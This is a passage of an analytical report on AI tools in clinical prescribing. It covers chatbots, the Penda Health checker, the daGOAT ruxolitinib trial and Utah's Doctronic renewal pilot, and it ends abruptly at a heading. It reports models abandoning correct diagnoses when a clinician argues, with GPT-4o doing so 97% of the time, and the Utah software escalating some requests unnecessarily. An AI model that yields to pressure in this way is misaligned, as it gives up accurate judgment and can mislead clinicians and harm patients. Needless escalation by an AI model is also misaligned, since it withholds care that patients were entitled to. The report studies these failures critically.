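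Arguing with the model is also an unreliable test, because it may give up a right answer or keep a wrong one. Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician argue for a diagnosis after the model had chosen one. GPT-4o switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one every time, but it also switched from the right one to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning gave up right answers only 6% to 7% of the time, but it corrected wrong ones only about 27% of the time.

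Adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning restored most of the lost accuracy in the three models the researchers tested, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of 20 runs cut the average share of potentially fatal steps repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, while preserving 73.1% of the helpful ones. This comparison overstates the filter's benefit, because the 32.1% includes steps that appeared just once in 20 runs.

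The study tested diagnoses and next steps in simulated conversations, not the choice of a drug. But a doctor who settles on the wrong diagnosis will often prescribe the wrong drug, and a model that repeats the mistake removes a chance to catch it.

### Doctors who consult a flawed model

Language models' suggestions can also influence physicians. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026), published in *NEJM AI* and summarised in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the flawed suggestions did significantly worse.

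The trial tested diagnosis, so it does not show how often doctors would accept the wrong drug, but it is still strong evidence of automation bias. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which evidently did not eliminate the bias. The course may have reduced it somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

The result fits the antidepressant experiment, in which wrong advice also lowered scores. One wrong claim in a fluent paragraph may be harder to spot than the extreme doses that intensive care doctors rejected in a simulation.

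### Chatbots that use a hospital's guidelines

General models often give poor antibiotic advice because the right drug depends on which bacteria are common locally and which drugs those bacteria resist. *Evaluating chain-of-thought prompting in a GPT chatbot for BCID2 interpretation and stewardship* compared a chatbot with a hospital's antibiotic specialists in interpreting a rapid test on blood cultures. Evaluators rated 63% of the chatbot's treatment recommendations as optimal and 8% as harmful or inadequate, compared with 94% and 0% for the specialists. Common errors included recommending drugs that were not effective against the patient's bacteria.

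Retrieval-augmented generation is an attempt to fix this. When a doctor asks a question, the software searches the hospital's guidelines for relevant passages, gives them to the model and tells it to answer from them. Eyre, Corrigan and colleagues (2026), in *An antibiotic chatbot*, built such a tool for Oxford University Hospitals. It finds passages by matching keywords and comparing meanings, and then a small model that the hospital can run itself writes the answer, in about 12 seconds.

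The chatbot attempted 186 of 200 simulated questions. Another language model judged 87% of those answers fully correct, 8% partly correct and 5% incorrect. Infection specialists reviewed answers to a separate set of questions written by people. For the 57 questions that the guidelines covered, they rated 81% of the answers fully correct. According to EMJ's *Antibiotic Chatbot Shows Promise but Safety Gaps Remain*, the errors included unsuitable antibiotics and wrong doses, and the chatbot did worse with complex patients, such as those with poor kidney function.

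The same small model did much better with the guidelines. Without them, it got 11% of the simulated questions fully right, and GPT-5.4, a far more capable model, got 46%. Answers were graded against the guidelines, so some of the GPT-5.4 answers marked wrong may have been reasonable medicine that differed from Oxford's policy.

The chatbot was weakest at abstaining when the guidelines did not cover a question. It identified only five of the nine human-written questions that fell outside them. Nine questions are too few for a precise estimate, but doctors often need the most help with patients whose problem is missing from the guidelines. Eyre and colleagues concluded that the chatbot needs further safety mechanisms before routine use.

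A second tool, Ask Eolas, seems better in theory. It adds a chatbot to an app that about 80% of hospitals in England use for their guidelines. Waldock, Gilchrist and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing quality of antimicrobial prescribing through ‘Ask Eolas’ (language model)*, randomly assigned 45 clinicians at one London hospital to write prescriptions for simulated patients using the chatbot, the ordinary app or PDFs of the guidelines. Clinicians using the chatbot were to make their own decision before seeing its answer.

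| Source of advice | Prescriptions that matched the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Ask Eolas | 15 of 15 |
| Ordinary app | 9 of 15 |
| PDF guidelines | 7 of 15 |

The paper reports p < 0.001 for both of Ask Eolas's advantages, but the counts give p-values of about 0.017 against the app and 0.002 against the PDFs. This is still good evidence that the chatbot helps clinicians follow a guideline, but much weaker evidence that it helps patients. A prescription counted as an error if any detail differed from the guideline, such as nine days of treatment instead of ten. Most of the errors with the PDFs concerned dose or duration, and a course one day too short does not delay the start of an effective drug.

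All 15 prescriptions written with Ask Eolas were correct, but a sample that small is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 20%. Because there were no errors, the trial could not show whether clinicians would notice a wrong answer. Clinicians were more confident with Ask Eolas than with the PDFs (a median of 94 out of 100, compared with 72), but that does not show whether they would catch a mistake.

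### A model that checks the plan

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years' training and a year's internship see patients on their own. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officers' decisions. The officer types the history, diagnosis and prescription as usual. Whenever the officer moves on from one of these fields, the model reads the record so far, along with a summary of local guidelines, and returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, with or without changing the plan.

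Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. An earlier version gave advice only on request, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared officers with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who rated the notes found 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool. Officers using it avoided a treatment error in about one visit in 14, which implies treatment error rates of roughly 55% without it and 48% with it. In the earlier formula, the check had a *c* of about 0.13 and almost no waiting time. Officers also seemed to learn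 from the warnings, as the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

Penda and OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, ran the study together. The raters judged only the officers' notes, so a tool that prompts officers to write fuller ones can improve the ratings even if patients get the same drugs.

A randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients then measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) that treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the comparison group. The groups were unevenly spread across clinics, and one clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8%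 higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because the AI group had a slightly higher failure rate before adjustment. One of the researchers told the broadcaster that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Expert reviewers again preferred the AI group's written treatment plans, but prescribing changed less. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76% of the AI group and 79% of the comparison group received antibiotics. Only 315 patients had such a fever, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

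Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 72% of cases. Much of the tool's potential benefit was therefore lost after it issued the alert, as with the INSPIRE antibiotic prompt.

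A review of red alerts cannot show how often the tool gave a green tick to a wrong plan. Such mistakes are a concern because GPT-4o was among the models most likely to adopt a clinician's errors in experiments by Lopez and colleagues. Penda asks the model to look for faults, which may make it more critical, but checking this would require a review of green ticks.

### Which opinion should come first

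An AI model of unknown quality is safer when it checks a clinician's treatment plan than when it proposes one for the clinician to check. An error in a proposed plan reaches the patient if the clinician accepts it. A weak model does less damage as a checker because the clinician's plan stands unless the clinician changes it. If the model misses an error, the patient is no worse off than without the software, provided the clinician has not become careless by relying on it to catch mistakes. However, using a very good model only as a checker gives up much of its benefit, since clinicians can dismiss correct advice.

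Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), directly compared how well physicians diagnosed when they answered before the model and when they answered after it. Seventy US physicians worked on written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. They scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they answered first and 85% when the model did. The difference between the two orders could easily be chance, but the model-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. The model alone scored 87%.

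Physicians in that trial did better by moving towards the answers of a model that was usually right. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, where the researchers had planted errors, the same tendency did harm. The better order depends on whether the model or the clinician is more accurate for the patients concerned, and nobody has measured that for most drug choices.

Everett and colleagues also found that the physician's diagnoses influenced their model's own. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them first, and 3% when it had not. Lopez and colleagues suggest getting an easily swayed model's answer before giving it the clinician's view. This keeps the model's answer independent but exposes the clinician to automation bias.

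Software can avoid both problems by giving the model the facts of the case without the clinician's opinion, then withholding its answer until the clinician has chosen a drug. Any disagreement is then between two independent judgments, and the software could refer the case to a pharmacist or senior doctor. The extra step should be cheap, since Penda's checks cost about four cents per patient. It would still need a trial in prescribing, because clinicians might dismiss the late advice as often as Penda's officers did.

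Even then, the model can use only what someone has recorded. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult flagged his raised heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The model could not have flagged the heart rate if nobody had entered it. Penda therefore set the tool to show a red alert when vital signs are missing.

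## A trial in which software prescribed and doctors could refuse

Penda's clinical officers wrote the prescription and the software checked it. In a trial at the Institute of Hematology & Blood Diseases Hospital in Tianjin, China, software called daGOAT instead proposed the drug, and the doctor or patient could refuse it. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence prescribing a drug to prevent severe acute graft-versus-host disease*, call this arrangement "conditional autonomous" AI. The drug was ruxolitinib, a tablet that dampens the immune system, and the patients had just received a transplant of blood-forming cells.

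### Why the drug has to start before symptoms

These transplants treat leukaemia and other blood diseases by replacing the patient's blood-forming cells with a donor's. Doctors look for a donor with the same HLA markers, which immune cells use to tell the body's own tissue from foreign tissue. In a half-matched transplant, usually from a parent, child or sibling, about half of the markers differ. The donor's immune cells may then attack the patient's skin, gut and liver, a complication called graft-versus-host disease.

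*Dynamic forecasting of severe acute graft-versus-host disease after transplantation* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2022) studied 584 adults at the Tianjin hospital, nearly all with half-matched transplants. Within 100 days, 16% developed severe acute graft-versus-host disease, and their hazard of death over three years was 3.3 times that of the other patients. Half the cases began by day 29 after the transplant. Steroids are the first treatment, and if they fail, only 5% to 30% of patients survive, according to *Development and Validation of a Cytokine‐Based Predictive Model for Acute GvHD*.

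A preventive drug therefore has to start while the patient still looks well. All patients already get standard prevention, and adding ruxolitinib for everyone has risks, because it suppresses the donor's immune cells, which also fight infection and destroy leftover leukaemia cells.

### From daily measurements to a dose

In the trial, daGOAT followed more than 140 changing measurements per patient, according to Chen and Gale (2026), in *Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology*. The dataset behind the model includes temperature, fluid lost through diarrhoea, blood counts and levels of immune cells. Each day the software adds up points:

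score on day t = ρ(z) + Σ θ_k(x_k, τ)

Here ρ(z) is the contribution of facts known at the time of the transplant, such as the patient's disease and the source of the cells. The sum covers every measurement *k* on each of the last 14 days, τ. The model sorts each measurement into a low, middle or high band, and the points for a band are

θ = log[(a + 0.1) / (b + 0.1)]

Here *a* is the share of past patients who developed severe disease in the following 14 days whose measurement fell in that band, and *b* is the same share among the other patients. Suppose 40% of the first group and 20% of the second had a low platelet count on day 20. A low count that day then adds log(0.5 / 0.3), or about 0.5. A missing measurement adds nothing. The same reading can add a different number of points on different days, because the immune system is recovering.

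The software then places the patient in one of three risk classes, each with a fixed treatment. The doses come from the trial's registry entry, as reproduced on a website about clinical trials (Syfrah, 2022).

| Risk class | Treatment added to standard prevention |
|---|---|
| High | Ruxolitinib, 5 mg twice a day |
| Moderate | Ruxolitinib, 2.5 mg twice a day |
| Low | None |

Patients were to take the tablets until at least day 60 and stop after day 100. If a patient's count of neutrophils, the white cells that fight bacteria, fell below 0.1 billion per litre, doctors could halve the dose or pause the drug until the count recovered. That threshold is a fifth of the level that shows the transplant has taken.

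daGOAT predicts risk, and a rule turns that risk into a dose. The score does not estimate how much ruxolitinib would help a particular patient. It also treats the measurements as independent, so a fever and a fast pulse caused by the same infection count as separate evidence. The score can rank patients, but its calibration needs checking before anyone reads it as a probability.

### Two kinds of error

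Liu and colleagues tested the model on 519 earlier patients and 65 later ones. They measured the chance that a patient who will develop severe disease scores higher than one who won't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On day 23, the model's best day, that chance was 0.78 in the earlier patients and 0.94 in the later ones. The second figure is uncertain because 65 patients would include only about ten severe cases at the usual rate.

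The researchers also compared the highest-scoring sixth of patients with everyone else. Over the next two weeks, the high scorers' hazard of severe disease was 2.1 times that of the others in the earlier patients (confidence interval 1.0 to 4.2) and 18 times in the later ones (4 to 86). To see why the difference between these figures matters, suppose there are 600 patients on day 23, of whom 72 will develop severe disease within two weeks, and software flags the 100 with the highest scores.

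| | If flagged patients have about twice the risk | If they have about 18 times the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Future cases flagged | 21 | 57 |
| Future cases missed | 51 | 15 |
| Patients flagged needlessly | 79 | 43 |

A missed patient gets no extra protection, and doctors start treatment only when the disease appears. A patient flagged needlessly takes an immunosuppressant for weeks and risks infection, low blood counts and perhaps a return of the leukaemia. Adding a moderate class reduces misses but exposes more people to the drug.

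The right cut-off depends on how bad each error is. If the drug prevents a share *e* of severe cases, severe disease does harm *L* and a course of the drug does harm *H*, then treatment is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above

H / (eL)

Suppose the drug prevents 70% of cases and severe disease is 20 times as bad as a course of tablets. The risk cut-off for treatment is then 1 / (0.7 × 20), or about 7%. With the weaker model in the table, unflagged patients still have a 10% risk, so doctors should treat everyone and ignore the software. With the stronger model, their risk is 3%, and the software spares most patients a drug they don't need.

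### What 115 patients could show

The trial enrolled 115 patients from January 2023. It ran at one hospital with a single group of patients, without randomisation or blinding. Its main outcome was severe disease within 100 days, and its other outcomes included infections, relapse and survival. The registry entry gives no results.

The trial's design limits what even an excellent result could prove. The researchers could compare their patients only with people outside the trial, such as past patients, 16% of whom became severely ill, and care may have improved since then. A low rate of severe disease also could not show whether the model chose well or the drug helps most people who take it. The invented figures below assume that 16% of 115 patients would become severely ill without the drug, and that the drug prevents 70% of these cases among those who take it.

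| Who gets ruxolitinib | Patients treated | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 18 |
| Half, chosen at random | 58 | 12 |
| Half, chosen by a model that finds 80% of future cases | 58 | 8 |
| Everybody | 115 | 6 |

Choosing patients by coin toss would look successful compared with the historical rate. A trial this small could not reliably show a difference between the coin toss and the good model.

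The low-risk patients provide a clearer test of the model because they got no extra drug. If many of them became severely ill, the model was missing cases. If high-risk patients stayed well, the drug may have protected them, or they may never have been in danger. Even the low-risk result would be imprecise, because if none of 50 low-risk patients became severely ill, their true risk could still be about 6%.

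The ambiguity could also mislead later versions of the model. If developers retrain it on patients whom ruxolitinib protected, it may learn to associate their warning signs with low risk, as the pneumonia algorithm did with asthma.

### The case for giving everyone the drug

Ruxolitinib does seem to prevent graft-versus-host disease in patients whom no model has selected. *Efficacy and safety of ruxolitinib for graft-versus-host disease prophylaxis* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) pooled 12 studies with 406 patients who took it alongside standard prevention. Severe acute disease occurred in 2.9% (confidence interval 0.6% to 5.2%), compared with about 15% of transplant patients in general. Most of the studies had no comparison group, and Xie and colleagues rate the evidence as low-level. *Gastrointestinal acute graft versus host disease* describes a trial in patients with aplastic anaemia,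 a failure of the bone marrow. None of those on ruxolitinib became severely ill, compared with 15.8% of the controls.

The most relevant comparison is probably *A Multicenter Randomized Controlled Trial of Low-Dose Ruxolitinib for Gvhd Prophylaxis* (Wu and Shi, 2024), which tested the drug in half-matched transplants. Xie and colleagues list a randomised trial by Wu's team that used 5 or 10 mg a day, the same daily totals as daGOAT's two doses. Moderate or severe disease occurred in 7.8% of patients on the drug, half the rate of severe disease alone in Tianjin's past patients, although the hospitals and patients differed.

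The main argument for giving the drug only to selected patients is its side effects. In the pooled studies, cytomegalovirus reactivated in 31% of patients and Epstein-Barr virus in 19%. Both viruses lie dormant in most adults and can cause serious illness when immunity is weak. But these rates are very uncertain, and other preventive regimens have similar or higher ones. Xie and colleagues found too little data to say how many patients became ill from the viruses. If a short course is fairly harmless, there is little reason to withhold it from low-risk patients, and little benefit in using daGOAT to select who receives it.

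The team has planned a larger trial that will randomly assign 438 patients to daGOAT-guided ruxolitinib or standard prevention alone. Its registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2026), listed it as not yet recruiting in May 2026, with the main results due after the end of 2027. If the groups are equal in size, the trial could reliably detect a fall in severe disease from 16% to about 7%. It will show whether daGOAT-guided ruxolitinib works, but not whether the model is needed, because it lacks a group that gets ruxolitinib regardless of the model's score.

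That omission is understandable, because detecting a difference between using the good model and treating everyone would take about 1,700 patients in each group at the table's invented rates. A more practical trial would score every patient, then randomise the drug within each risk class. If low-risk patients gained almost nothing from the drug and high-risk patients gained a lot, that would justify using the model to decide who gets it.

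The best time to start the drug is also uncertain. The new trial will classify patients between days 17 and 23, but a quarter of past adult cases had begun by day 24, so some patients will become ill before the drug can have much effect. *Immediate versus delayed short-course ruxolitinib for acute GVHD prophylaxis*, a 2026 study, compared starting on day 1 with waiting until the transplant had taken. It had 39 patients, whose doctors had chosen the timing, so it cannot establish which approach is better.

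### Other hospitals

One hospital's result may not hold at other hospitals, particularly because the points daGOAT assigns depend on the day after transplant. Chinese hospitals use one regimen, the Beijing Protocol, for about 94% of half-matched transplants, and immune recovery under it follows a different course from recovery elsewhere. A blood count that is alarming on day 20 in Tianjin might be normal that day in a hospital using another regimen. Even within the Tianjin hospital, severe disease typically began on day 17 in children and day 29 in adults, and the researchers fitted a separate model for each group.

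The software also needs a lot of data. In the 65 later patients, accuracy approached its peak only when the model used at least 80% of the changing measurements. A hospital that rarely measures immune cells would be missing some of these, and because missing measurements add no points, a patient could score low only because nobody had run the test.

Standard prevention is also changing. OncLive's *Sitagliptin Added to ATG-Based Prophylaxis Reduces Acute GVHD After Alternative Donor Transplant* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which adding sitagliptin, a diabetes tablet, significantly reduced moderate and severe acute graft-versus-host disease. If hospitals adopt it, fewer patients will be at high enough risk to need ruxolitinib, and a model built on patients from 2012 to 2021 will need recalibrating.

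### Whether a right to refuse is oversight

Doctors and patients in the Tianjin trial could change or decline any prescription. Chen and Gale write that most agreed to let the AI prescribe. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026) call compliance "high" in *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*. Neither article reports how many prescriptions people accepted, changed or refused.

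A high acceptance rate would be hard to interpret. If 5% of the prescriptions were wrong, there would be about six errors among 115 patients, and the acceptance rate would be 95% if doctors caught them all and 100% if they signed everything. Enrolment also removed some likely refusals, because patients had to consent and doctors could exclude anyone who could not tolerate ruxolitinib or for whom taking part carried great risk.

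A bigger problem is that the right to refuse covers only one of the software's two possible errors. A doctor can decline ruxolitinib for a patient who doesn't need it, but when the software wrongly classes a patient as low-risk, it writes no prescription for the doctor to refuse. This second error is more likely to delay effective treatment, and someone has to check for it separately.

Doctors are also poorly placed to judge the ranking, because a score based on 140 measurements over 14 days can have nearly 2,000 terms. Chen and Gale argue that such software is safe only with skilled physicians, who can evaluate its recommendations. But they also cite a study of breast cancer in which specialists said they needed 15 facts to decide on a transplant and in practice used three or four. That finding supports using software that weighs more facts, but it gives little reason to expect the same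 specialists to notice when the software weighs them wrongly. Doctors are more likely to catch problems outside the score, such as a new infection or a drug interaction.

It also matters what happens when no doctor responds. Zhang and colleagues propose a screen on which the software fills in the whole prescription and the doctor clicks "Submit", edits it or clicks "Void". An unread prescription is not issued under that design, so it is prior review, even though the word "autonomous" suggests otherwise. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons*, describe a slightly different version, in which the prescription goes ahead by default if the doctor reviews it and does not veto it. If a hospital's software also counted silence as a review, the arrangement would become autonomous prescribing. That risk is unnecessary here, because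 the tablets are meant to prevent a disease that usually starts days or weeks later, so waiting an hour for a signature would do almost no harm.

Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, want a pharmacist explicitly involved whenever AI starts a treatment or changes a dose. A pharmacist would probably catch more interactions and dosing errors but, like the doctor, would not see a high-risk patient whom the software had missed. To find such patients, the hospital could have a specialist reassess some of those scored as low-risk without seeing the score, and track how many of them become ill. It could also plant wrong prescriptions in a simulation, as the intensive care researchers did, to find out whether doctors use their right to refuse.

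### What Chinese physicians want

Zhang and colleagues surveyed physicians across China between May and September 2025 and analysed 2,708 responses. Of these physicians, 78% said they would be ready within five years to use AI that prescribes drugs. While 74% thought it would suit conditions with standard treatment guidelines, only 44% thought it would suit decisions with many variables, the kind daGOAT makes.

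Two-thirds of respondents cared more about medical AI not interfering with their autonomy than about its effectiveness. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a preference for software that doctors can overrule. That is a reasonable reading, but the question was about medical AI in general and did not describe the two kinds of prescribing.

The 78% is probably too high. Hospital managers invited the participants, and researchers were in the room while they answered. According to the protocol by Shen and colleagues, participants first watched a video that said AI prescribing might "unleash new productivity gains" and mentioned the government's plans for AI. Shen and colleagues also wrote in the protocol that they were interested in learning how to "nudge" reluctant physicians. The researchers excluded 785 people who did not finish, answered too fast or failed quality checks. Even if none of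 those excluded would be ready within five years, 61% of all participants would be, so the willingness seems real.

Only 54% of the physicians counted a trustworthy way of monitoring the quality, bias and safety of AI prescriptions among their priorities for governing the software. When they ranked five features of prescribing software, they put convenience and proven effectiveness well ahead of governance.

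## Utah's pilots of prescriptions issued by AI

Utah is testing AI prescribing on people at home, who may never meet the doctor whose name is on the prescription, whereas the Tianjin trial took place inside a specialist hospital. The first pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026 and covers renewals of clinicians' existing prescriptions. In October the state announced another, with Nolla Health, for first prescriptions for acne. In both pilots, doctors approve every prescription at the start and are meant to become less involved as the software proves reliable.

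Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can agree with a regulator to temporarily set aside particular rules for one company. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the main purpose of these agreements is to gather evidence on whether a rule should change, and that an agreement is not an endorsement of the product.

### What Doctronic may renew

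The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which is the version the parties signed in October 2025. The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list has 192 eligible drugs, from vitamins and ibuprofen to statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners.

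A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks that the name matches and reads the drug and dose. It then searches Surescripts, a national prescription database, for more recent records. It asks the patient why they take the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it approves the renewal and sends it to the patient's pharmacy, labelled as coming from an AI.

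The software must escalate to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines, or if an answer raises a safety concern. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one. But if the software can't verify a patient's identity or prescription, it gives them an email address for technical support, even if they are about to run out of tablets.

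Renewing a prescription is a decision that the patient should stay on the current drug. A woman whose blood-pressure tablet has stopped controlling her blood pressure may feel well and tell the software that it works. A 90-day renewal can then delay effective treatment by up to three more months. The agreement limits how many renewals a patient can have before seeing a clinician, but does not specify the limit.

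### Three phases

| Phase | Patients | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

In phase one of Doctronic's pilot, a doctor reviews renewals before they are issued. The AI begins prescribing autonomously in phase two, but the agreement still requires a doctor to check every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the phase two review as a 10% sample.

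In phase three, a doctor's review protects few individual patients. If reviewers read 10% of renewals, they can catch at most about 10% of the errors, however careful they are. The sample is better understood as a way to measure the software's performance, though it detects rare errors poorly. Suppose the software makes 1,000 renewals a month and 1% are seriously wrong. A 10% sample would include at least one of those ten errors in about 65% of months, and a 5% sample in about 40%.

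The original threshold for leaving phase one, 250 patients, was also low for a list of 192 drugs. Doctors might review many renewals of common statins and none of a particular blood thinner. The AI office later changed the rule so that each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. If the groups are the nine classes in the original list, doctors would review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group advanced. The five drugs in the class for preventing blood clots would average 50 each. This is an improvement, although 250 renewals without a serious error would still be compatible with a true serious-error rate of about 1.2%.

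The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no thresholds for passing. The state was stricter with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion needs more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

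### Rules the state agreed not to enforce

The Division of Professional Licensing enforces Utah's rules on who may practise medicine. Under the office's agreement with Doctronic, the division will not act against the company for unlawful conduct when the software authorises a renewal within the agreed limits. The agreement also relaxes the telehealth rules. The software counts as having taken a proper history if it follows the agreed steps, and state telehealth law does not require it to create a medical record and make it available to the patient.

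Another clause protects the doctor named on the prescription. The division will not enforce its rules on unlawful or unprofessional conduct against a clinician who relies on the software "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient or another healthcare provider. Once prior review ends, one doctor could be named on thousands of renewals they have never read.

This is hard to reconcile with the FAQ, where the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the licensing standards for the responsible professionals as "untouched" and says an accountable practitioner stands behind every order. Patients can still sue, and according to the FAQ, companies must insure against malpractice involving AI or cover the cost themselves. But a licensing body can act against a careless doctor before anyone is hurt, which a lawsuit usually can't do. The agreement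 removes some of that power over the person whose name is supposed to reassure the pharmacist.

### The board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the AI office that it had learned of the pilot only after it had started, and recommended suspending it immediately. The board's main clinical argument was that every refill requires a new assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and benefit, and that patients who keep refilling without one "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years."

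The state refused the next day. The two agencies replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The agencies described the board as advisory and suggested that writing such a letter outside a public meeting sidestepped the state's open-meetings law.

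The reply addresses the board's objection only for phase one. The board objected to a programme designed to remove physician approval, and requiring that approval at first does not show that it can safely be removed later. The state said phase two would start only after the software had shown consistent safety, but the agreement included no numerical standard for judging this.

The board's letter also has a weakness, because it compares the software with careful reassessment at every refill, which many doctors don't do. As the AI office later pointed out, a covering clinician often approves refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, though the office conceded that national data on how thorough these reviews are is limited. Software that asks every patient about side effects could do better than a doctor who approves refills without asking.

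The American College of Physicians wrote to the board's chair that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening illness or a complication of the drug. It opposes letting AI approve renewals unless a physician reviews them and is accountable for them at the time.

The board's chair, Alan Smith, said members were essentially told that they had no say. He was speaking for himself in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report. In the same report, Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought FDA permission, which federal device law may require. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

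### The 99.2% figure

Doctronic states in its application that its software's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. The figure comes from a study, co-written by the company's two founders, of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits rather than renewals. An urgent-care visit usually starts with a new complaint, while the hard part of a renewal is noticing that a long-standing drug should be changed or stopped.

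The measure also seems lenient. The software's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of the visits and differed in about 95, yet only four treatment plans failed to match. In at least 91 visits, then, the plans counted as aligned even though the software and the clinician named different illnesses. That may be reasonable for minor infections that need the same advice, but it is unclear how specific the plans were. The study supports the claim that Doctronic's advice resembles a clinician's in urgent care. It doesn't show that patients recovered, and it provides almost no evidence about renewals. An analysis in *JAMA Health Forum*, summarised in TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, also found limited evidence from before the launch, though it credited the state with meaningful guardrails.

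### What doctors found in phase one

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The counts below are per 100 renewal requests, based on percentages that Fierce Healthcare reported.

| Software's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 2 |
| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | 19 |
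| Escalate | Escalation was overcautious | 9 |

The software separated requests that could be renewed from those that needed a physician's review. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended and considered 31% of its escalations unnecessary. They would have agreed far less often if it had approved every request. Its most common error was escalating requests unnecessarily, which does less harm than a wrong renewal because it sends the patient to a physician.

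The more widely quoted figure is 97%, the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on an economics blog, called the results "very reasonable" based on this figure. But the second physician reviewed only cases where the first had disagreed, so the second opinion could only raise the rate. A fairer check would also have sent a second physician some of the renewals the first had agreed with. Even 97% falls short of the standard the state set for Legion, although the two pilots may count agreement differently.

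State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, reports that clinicians agreed with the software as often as with each other. That is encouraging if the disagreements are matters of taste, but safety depends on whether the software's mistakes are worse than a doctor's. The state's evidence on this is favourable so far. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, at about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and the reported disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. But doctors were checking every renewal, so the absence of incidents is evidence about the software and its reviewers together. An outside security test also found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, though the office judged that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical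 users.

The results also call for caution because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who were judging a decision the software had already made. The state has started an independent evaluation, which should help with the second problem. Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The software would then approve some of the nine requests it had escalated overcautiously, but it could also approve some of the 19 that physicians thought it was right to escalate. The agreement rate for the old settings would not apply to the new ones, so the count of reviewed cases ought to restart after such a change.

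The most important limitation is that physicians judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention kidney disease, the software and the physician would both miss it, and their agreement would count as a success.

### The records the software cannot see

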